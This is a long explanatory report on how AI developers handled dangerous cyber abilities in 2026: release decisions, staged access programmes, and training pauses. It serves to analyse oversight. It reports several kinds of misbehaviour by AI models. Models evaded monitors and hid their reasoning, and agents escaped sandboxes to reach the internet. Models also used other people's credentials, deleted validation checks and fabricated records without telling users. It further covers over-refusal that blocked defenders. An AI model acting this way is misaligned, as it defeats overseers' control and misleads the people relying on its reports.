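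The Decoder pointed out that Altman's principles also serve as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. The principles leave OpenAI room to change course. Altman can imagine periods when the company would give up some of its users' freedom for more resilience, and the summer of 2026 was arguably one.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the rollout on 3 September, some weeks late. A spokesperson told reporters that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time over safety (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

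The most quoted evidence for the rating is Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and has to turn the flaw into an attack. An automatic grader checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any attempt reaches the final milestone. Astra scored 100% even on its lowest reasoning setting.

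OpenAI distrusts this result because the flaws were already public and may have been in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination. In one task, the model failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to break in. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a wider set of 869 known flaws that gives no credit for using a different flaw, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

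OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran code of its choosing far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed much less output. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers. These discoveries are better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised flaws that nobody had published.

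OpenAI's security experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise for safety but not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. The browser result needed one human correction, so it may not fully meet the framework's condition of "without human intervention".

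One outside company, Irregular, tested Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI published the results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The tests confirm a large jump in ability, but not the success against hardened systems that both of OpenAI's definitions of Critical require. OpenAI may have given the model more time and computing power than Irregular did, since its experts let Astra run up to 64 subagents at once.

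OpenAI did not defend the release by playing down what Astra could do. It argued that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its staff considered three catastrophes:

- an attack on widely used software that spreads by itself
- disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- a break-in to the international financial system costing billions of dollars

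For each, they assessed how far Astra reduced the skill, time and money an attacker would need. OpenAI then pointed to stronger refusals, better alignment and live monitoring. It also reported that, in retrospective tests, the safeguards it had been using on released models would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership worked from an internal report longer than the published summary.

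OpenAI also disclosed evidence against release. When told to evade the company's monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, and it could control what it revealed in its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. OpenAI gave more weight to the tests in which Astra stayed within security limits more reliably than its predecessor.

### What the public received

OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed, but restricted what the public can do with it. Ordinary users can have Astra review code for security problems, but not search for flaws on a large scale or chain exploits together. OpenAI also blocks some help with biology, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus.

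In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed only 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, small demonstrations that a flaw is real. Defenders use these to decide what to fix first, so the restriction affects them as well as attackers. OpenAI acknowledged this, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and the Daybreak programme is meant to restore this help to defenders. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version, which refuses most requests that could help either attackers or defenders.

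OpenAI predicted "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. Its checks could slow or stop work that had no obvious connection to security, especially when an agent ran for a long time. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review what happened and continue, but a task running through the API just stops.

Astra is therefore weaker evidence for broad access than it first appears. OpenAI released the model to the public but tried to block its Critical abilities for almost everyone. If the release goes well, that will support broad access to Astra's other abilities, but it will provide little evidence about whether a developer can safely give everyone the Critical ones.

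### Open weights and faster releases

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, takes the argument about power further than OpenAI does. On 10 August, three days after OpenAI's warning about Astra, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer. The 30-billion-parameter model can carry out tasks on a laptop or a PC with one graphics card, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*.

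Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with it, "The Future is for Everyone". He warned against leaving superintelligence under the control of a few people, businesses or governments, or of "AI itself", as Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. He argued that most other labs build AI for companies and institutions, so their success would shift power away from individuals. He found the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" to be "inherently problematic", according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

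Anyone with a copy of Muse Glimmer can run it without Meta's permission, and Meta can't withdraw it or change what it refuses, so open weights avoid the difficulty in OpenAI's version. The Hugging Face breach also gave supporters of open weights a good example. While responding to the attack, Hugging Face tried Anthropic's models, which refused to help, and it had to turn to an open Chinese model.

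Open weights spread power more widely when the open models are more capable. In October, Meta released a larger open model, Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by some margin. Without it, by his count, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been ahead of every Western one. He described the American models as now "behind but relevant". Publishing models that trail the frontier gives people a real alternative, but the companies that keep their best weights private still have the most capable models.

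Zuckerberg accepts some checks before release. He promised that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve its safety criteria. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘개방형 AI’ 복귀 메타, “초인공지능 독점 안 돼” 오픈AI·앤트로픽 직격* adds that he wants governments to examine models during training, so that their review doesn't delay public access. Earlier in the year, Meta had declined to publish Muse Spark's weights for safety reasons, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Meta also has a commercial motive for openness, because it had fallen behind its closed rivals and free models are a way to win back developers.

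The Trump administration has also leaned toward open weights. In August it told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. Nobody can recall these models once they are released, so exempting them makes more sense as a way to compete with China than as a way to manage risk. The administration differs from Zuckerberg on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. It has vowed to stop Chinese companies from using the technique to copy American models, while Zuckerberg defends it as a right to learn from anything one can observe. Kyunghyang Shinmun describes an existing US policy of delaying the release of the most advanced models by a month.

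Google DeepMind has been releasing models faster. It launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). It made Carbon, which it calls its most powerful model, available to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers alike" (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led the lab since August, told the Financial Times in late November that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He attributed the faster pace to AI systems that help develop their successors, and said people would continue to oversee the process.

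In his reported remarks, Kavukcuoglu described success against competitors but did not argue that fast release is safe. Releasing four models in 36 days is also hard to reconcile with the idea that society adapts to each new level of ability before the next arrives. Some of the four are cheaper or faster variants, which require less adaptation than a new frontier model would. But a defender of this pace has to rely on the arguments about benefits and power, because the argument about adaptation counts against it.

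### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some who want faster release suspect that developers exaggerate the danger. A company that calls its product too dangerous for the public is also telling customers how powerful it is. In 2019, some researchers accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt over GPT-2. Zuckerberg makes a related charge in his essay, where he says he can't understand why people who believe AI will eliminate most jobs, and much of humanity's sense of purpose, are in such a hurry to build it. The Korean reporter 설 (2026), in *저커버그, '폐쇄형' 오픈AI·앤트로픽 정조준⋯"소수 기업이 독점해선 안 돼*, took this to be aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

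The suspicion is reasonable because, according to Forlini, OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Astra's ability to break into well-protected systems would interest anyone buying such a product.

Checking whether the warnings are true is more useful than the usual reply, which is that they cost OpenAI money. OpenAI delayed Astra by weeks, pays for monitoring and annoys some customers with false alarms, but the publicity could be worth a few weeks' delay. OpenAI's agents did break into another company's systems in July, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week later, which makes the company look bad. In its own tests, Irregular used Astra to find new flaws. The maintainers who received OpenAI's reports can also check whether the reported flaws are real.

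A warning can be both true and good for business, so the charge is best taken as a reason to demand outside testing. It is strongest where OpenAI's claims go beyond what outsiders have confirmed, especially on fully hardened targets. OpenAI has withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra defeated, to protect users until the makers fix the flaws. That is responsible, but for now the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account.

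### When the first serious harm is irreversible

Learning from release works well when mistakes are frequent, visible and easy to correct. If Astra refuses too many harmless requests, for example, customers complain and OpenAI adjusts its filters. Learning from release works less well for the catastrophes on OpenAI's list. A self-spreading attack would continue after OpenAI closed the account of the person who started it, and a new pathogen would be worse.

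Experience is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose each release carried a 2% chance of catastrophe. A developer could make 20 releases and still have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no catastrophe (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Its staff would probably have grown more confident, though they had learned very little about the risk that mattered most. GPT-2's harmless release is a weak precedent for the same reason, and also because GPT-2 was far less capable than current frontier models.

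Altman concedes much of this. He wrote that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company should err "on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relax its limits as evidence comes in. He also expects that developers will sometimes have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which abilities are dangerous enough to need this caution, and whether anyone can identify them before release.

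Defenders of broad access have two better replies. The first is that disasters often follow smaller failures, so a developer that watches its users closely may see blocked attacks and minor incidents in time to act. This works only if the harm builds up gradually and the monitoring catches it, and OpenAI warns that its monitor for misaligned behaviour may miss some cases or intervene too late. The second is that delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if patients die while a useful model waits for approval. This is a serious concern, but it applies to a specific model only if that model would have prevented the harm during the delay.

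Watching for warning signs helps much less with open weights, because the developer can't correct the copies people already have. For a model like Muse Glimmer, much therefore depends on the criteria that Meta's directors approve.

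## The case for giving verified users access first

Repairing software and attacking it take much the same skill, because both start with finding a flaw. A developer can't easily sell the public a model that helps defenders find flaws without also helping attackers. But it can choose who gets the model while the flaws are still unpatched, and supporters of staged access want the people who maintain important systems to get it before everyone else.

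### Why the order matters

Suppose a model can find serious flaws in a web browser within hours, and its developer releases it to everyone at once. The browser's maker has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, test it and get it onto a very large number of devices. An attacker needs only one flaw and a working exploit, so the attacker will often finish first. Giving the maker access a few weeks earlier could let the maker finish first instead.

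The argument also needs a reason not to withhold the model from everyone. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of similar ability within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, a developer that withholds its model from everyone will have protected nobody by the time the rival models arrive. OpenAI made a similar argument in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026), writing that defenders "have a narrowing window to prepare".

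The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts and how many flaws defenders fix in that time. The argument is much weaker outside computing, because a software maker can fix a flaw with an update, but nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen in a few weeks. The case for giving vetted biologists fuller access therefore rests mainly on the research they can do.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

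On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led to this decision.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model chained several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported that all of these had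 since been patched. These examples are better evidence than the total count because outsiders can check the patches.

Anthropic attributed the model's cyber skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Those skills are therefore hard to leave out of a model that customers want for programming.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model. In this programme, selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. The eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

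Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations for which losing control of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

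Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to release models of the same class eventually. In April, it said this would require safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these first on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would do less damage.

The condition was reasonable but vague, because Anthropic did not specify how strong the safeguards had to be to meet it. On 2 June the company wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released a Mythos-class model to the public.

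### One model in two forms

That model was Claude Fable 5. Anthropic sold the same underlying model to selected organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed.

Fable 5 works alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse and attempts at distillation. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, even though the customer is paying for the newest model. The user sees a notice when this happens. Anthropic reported that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

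This design helps explain how Anthropic changed its position within a week. On 2 June it had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. For Fable 5 it gave up much of the precision and sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the older model. It openly accepted overly broad safeguards in order to release the model sooner.

Mythos 5 went first to the Glasswing partners, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate programme to give biologists the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed but its cyber safeguards still on. Approved users therefore get only the abilities their approval covers. Anthropic had particular reason for care in biology because it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

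Both models soon went offline after a White House directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using them (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Anthropic kept the two-form design when it brought them back, and used it again for the 5.1 pair in September and the 5.2 pair on 9 November.

The public version has become less restrictive with each release. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). One founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. According to company figures reported in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Fable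 5.2 cut unnecessary blocks by roughly another 55% in early tests.

Generally available models now have cybersecurity abilities similar to those of restricted ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 67.6% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Restricting one model would therefore no longer contain these abilities, and Anthropic now decides which safeguards to relax for which user across several models.

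### How Anthropic checks applicants

At first, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for access through the Cyber Verification Program, which previously covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme's three tiers.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply by showing a government photo ID and describing the work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and attest to basic account security. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

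Red Team Access adds exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. They must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, and provide evidence of their work. For a testing firm, a recognised accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw is enough. A smaller firm without either can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report or a client reference. Anthropic aims to review applications in two weeks, but heavy demand has slowed reviews.

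The top tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users. Anthropic and the US government review each application together, with no target date. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also keeps customers' data by default to look for misuse, but exempts some organisations.

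These checks are better at establishing who an applicant is than what the applicant intends. A passport can confirm the applicant's name and a past credit for finding a flaw can show skill, but a criminal may have that skill too. Verification still deters misuse, because a person who has given a real name is easier to trace. Anthropic can enforce some of its security rules by technical means, such as keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply, but for background checks it relies largely on what the applicant tells it.

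### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement on 30 April, when it limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders. It had earlier criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted by AppSec Santa (2026), a software-security site.

In August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity tools and access programmes, and divided trusted access into Blue and Red. OpenAI designed Daybreak Blue to exempt approved defenders from the filters that screen requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse fewer requests, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

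OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal protections and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, so Blue made almost no difference for this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. It did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one test, but worse on another that also graded the quality of its reports. For some tasks, then, the main benefit of approval for Red is access to a model that refuses fewer requests.

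OpenAI checks users' identities, requires legal attestations, and monitors use. From September it required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password much less useful. It also strongly encouraged customers to let an automatic reviewer inspect risky actions by coding agents, because a model with fewer safeguards may cause harm that its verified user did not request.

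The newest models have stricter limits. OpenAI had planned to give more defenders access to Astra's advanced abilities through Daybreak Blue, but at the end of November, Blue approval alone still left the model's standard safeguards in place, according to OpenAI's help page. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only under Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. An individual researcher can therefore get fewer refusals on Anthropic's latest models but not on OpenAI's.

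Organisations already in Daybreak Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which came out in November, and OpenAI checks their security setup before giving them access.

Google also limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

The table compares the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. Those listed as in force still applied at the end of November.

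| Model or programme | Who qualifies | What they get | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations that Anthropic selected, and about 150 more from 2 June | The model itself, for defensive security work | Never broadly released; the public got a model of the same class, with safeguards, after nine weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Selected organisations at first; verified security professionals from 6 October; vetted biologists through a separate programme | The same model as Fable, with fewer cyber or biology safeguards | In force since 9 June |
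| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | In force since 10 August |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | In force since 10 August |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model | In force since November |

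### Who has to wait

Ten of Glasswing's eleven launch partners were large American companies, which could already afford some of the best security staff. A hospital or a small software firm probably needed the help more. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations by then.

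Anthropic answers that its partners maintain a very large share of the systems everyone else depends on. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Nairobi gets the fix with its next update. This is a good reason to start with the large firms, but doing so doesn't help protect software that an organisation wrote for itself or old machines that nobody updates.

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source code, and they may struggle to handle a flood of vulnerability reports even if they never use the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. On 21 August, more than four months after Glasswing began, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund pays in Claude credits, which cost Anthropic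 less than cash and can't be used to pay maintainers' wages.

OpenAI's open-source programme, Patch the Planet, deals with this problem more directly. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits remove duplicate reports, reassess how serious the flaws are and write patches before the maintainers see the final work, according to TestingCatalog. More than 30 projects had committed to take part, including Python, Go and cURL. The programme is a useful model for others, but it covers only a tiny fraction of the open-source projects in use.

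Both companies also let more people benefit without direct access. Since August, Claude Enterprise customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through the Claude Security tool. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model for an exploit. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* adds that customers can use Mythos 5.2 in the same way without verification. OpenAI lets approved security firms use its restricted models on behalf of customers, who don't get access themselves.

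Such products are probably the best answer to the complaint about small organisations, because one approved firm can serve many of them. But a list of unfixed flaws is also useful to attackers, so a scanner's safety depends on whether its operator can tell that customers own the code they submit.

Organisations outside the United States face an additional obstacle. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons an applicant might not get access, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities, and the risk that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

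These are real risks, but a rule based on an applicant's country also shuts out honest defenders who live there. Because the US government has a part in the top tier, a foreign power company may need approval from both an American business and the US government to test its own grid with the best tools. Anthropic has tried to widen the group. Its June expansion included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Both represent American allies, so we can infer little from their admission about how defenders elsewhere will fare.

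### When verification fails

A verification programme can fail if the developer approves the wrong person, if someone else gets hold of an approved account, or if an approved organisation employs a dishonest person.

Approving more organisations makes it more likely that at least one will lose control of an account. If each of 200 organisations independently had a 1% chance of this per year, the chance of at least one failure within the year would be about 87% (1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87). With thousands of organisations, a failure would be close to certain. Anthropic wants to reach hundreds of thousands of defenders, so it has to plan for unauthorised people getting access to some accounts.

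Supporters of staged access can reply that a stolen account is much less serious than stolen weights. The developer can close the account, and monitoring may reveal the theft before the thief has done much. Both companies have also tightened account security. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for the two higher tiers, and OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. These measures work against thieves but do little about an authorised user who has turned to crime, so the developer depends on monitoring to catch such users.

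Strict vetting also has a drawback, because refusals hurt defenders in an emergency, as Hugging Face found during the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. An organisation that first applies during an attack may wait two days for Defense Access, and much longer for broader access. Verification therefore helps most if defenders complete it before an attack, and small organisations are the least likely to have done so.

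A researcher writing for AppSec Santa reported that Claude blocked their security work in the morning and Anthropic approved their application that afternoon. The researcher thought it was sensible to block a stranger and then approve a known professional.

### What the developer gains

Exclusivity can also serve a company's commercial interests, because a restricted model attracts attention and gives the developer a reason to build close relationships with banks, cloud providers and governments. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton compared Anthropic's checks to banks' know-your-customer rules. He could not tell whether the company wanted to prevent harm or to protect itself from liability when someone uses AI in a major breach.

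The terms of access give mixed evidence. Mythos Preview was expensive, but Anthropic covered much of the early use with credits and gave access to Google, one of its main rivals. It now charges the same for Mythos 5.2, the restricted form, as for Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI warns customers that buying a contract does not guarantee Daybreak access. However, only Anthropic's Enterprise customers can get Mythos scans without verification, which gives organisations a reason to choose its more expensive plans.

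If a developer restricts access mainly for profit, the restriction should outlast the danger that justified it. Anthropic released a public Mythos-class model after nine weeks and has since relaxed its safeguards twice, which suggests that profit wasn't its main reason for restricting access. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic also earns more by selling a frontier model to everyone, and annoyed customers gave it a commercial reason to relax the safeguards. Outsiders could judge developers' motives more easily if developers published how many applicants they reject, from which countries and for what reasons.

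## The case for pausing until safeguards are ready

Checking who uses a model does little to prevent the model from taking unauthorized actions on its own, and it doesn't protect anyone during training. Supporters of pausing argue that developers should halt a release or training run when a model's abilities have outgrown the evidence that it is safe, and resume only when that evidence is sufficient.

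### What waiting buys

OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that safety evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A pause gives checkers time to finish when new models arrive faster than they can be checked. For example, a developer that finishes a new model every two months but needs three months to check one properly will either release each model with part of the checking undone or fall further behind with every model.

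Waiting for safeguards to catch up works only if the model's abilities don't advance in the meantime. A pause in training stops the developer's own models from advancing, but a delayed release doesn't, because the developer can keep training the successor. The gap between abilities and safeguards may then keep widening inside the company while the public waits.

A pause also shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop a run to those who want to continue it, so weak evidence counts against continuing. Supporters think the burden belongs there because an unnecessary week's pause delays the work by only a week, while an escaped agent can do permanent damage.

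The main difficulty with a pause is that some evidence comes only from running the model, so a developer that stops everything can't learn how a larger model behaves. In August, OpenAI compromised by pausing its largest training run and learning what it could from smaller ones. That is sensible, although some faults may appear only at full size.

Pausing also achieves little by itself. The developer has to use the time to build or test something, and has to set a condition for resuming that it could fail to meet. If training will resume in two weeks whatever the tests find, the pause only delays it.

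### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

OpenAI stopped some of its training or internal use of models at least six times between July and October 2026, and decided for itself when to resume.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What it did or required before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model for long-running tasks | Disclosed on 20 July | Built new tests from the model's failures |
| Frontier models that could run code or use internet-connected tools in its research clusters | From July | Reviewed each workload and added controls |
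| Astra and cyber work that fell short of new security requirements | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Required a move to more secure environments |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Strengthened and attacked its own research environments, and extended monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Sought more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
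| Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Had agents try to break out, then repaired what they found |

The first pause was narrow and covered a single model.

The second pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI restored a more limited and secure way to run code "fairly quickly" and then worked through the affected research one workload at a time. Some work resumed under the new controls and some needed further changes, so the pause had no single end date.

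When OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The new requirements show what OpenAI thought was wrong. Model-written code now had to run in a more isolated sandbox. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that an agent that took over one service would not automatically reach the internet, and removed shared services and permanent access rights that an intruder could exploit. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. That order fits the argument for pausing, since safety research resumed before much of the work that would make the models more capable.

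The two-week pause got the most attention. Fortune (2026) described it as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns. The trigger is less clear. OpenAI's post cites both the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, also wanted to prepare for similar developments outside the company. These reasons are compatible, but they make it hard to predict what would cause OpenAI to pause again.

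The restart conditions were also vague. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before it began its largest run, but its August post doesn't state how much evidence would be enough, and the run began ten days later.

The September pause, prompted by an incident in which a research model reached the internet, was the broadest. Press accounts differ on the date of the incident, but according to OpenAI's statement, as quoted by the Indian news agency ANI, the company resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after stopping, so the pause began on 20 September.

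This time OpenAI ran a test that it could fail, in which it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and connected to the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They could also pass messages between environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed.

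According to OpenAI, none of the escape routes it found was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a hidden route that takes real skill to use, or an easy one that the monitors would detect.

### Anthropic and Meta

The day after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause training.

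Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the setting where a model attempts training tasks, so a developer can stop using the riskiest ones and continue with the rest. Anthropic later also delayed pre-training, the first stage, which tends to delay everything that follows.

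Anthropic could say without contradiction that its guardrails worked and that some test environments needed repair. But the disclosure weakens the contrast Anthropic drew with OpenAI in August. By then, both companies had reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into other organisations' platforms, as Bloomberg later noted.

In mid-September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the wider industry did not need to slow down. His position is coherent if the dangers differ from model to model and each developer can be trusted to spot those in its own models. Supporters of a wider pause doubt that developers can be trusted to do this.

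### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was better at long tasks than its predecessor, but it did worse on deception and on staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September OpenAI decided that the model did not meet its standard for public release. The company was also dissatisfied with the model's reports to users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg.

These faults make each other worse. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a customer database. The agent lacks permission to change some records, finds an employee's password in a file and uses it. The company can change the password and check the records if the agent reports this, but won't know to do so if the agent reports only that the job is done.

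OpenAI has seen similar behaviour when auditing its models by having other AI agents search for ways to make them misbehave. It reports that models have used other people's credentials to finish a task and removed validation checks that were in their way, and that some made up replacement records without telling the user.

An improvement in long tasks also makes a scope problem more serious. An agent that oversteps on average once in every thousand actions, independently each time, has about a 10% chance of overstepping at least once in a task of 100 actions (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.10) and about a 63% chance in a task of 1,000 actions (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). Customers who give it longer jobs will see many more violations, even though its error rate per action is the same. A model meant for longer tasks therefore needs a lower error rate to be as safe as the one it replaces, but GPT-6.1 Astra's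 error rate had got worse.

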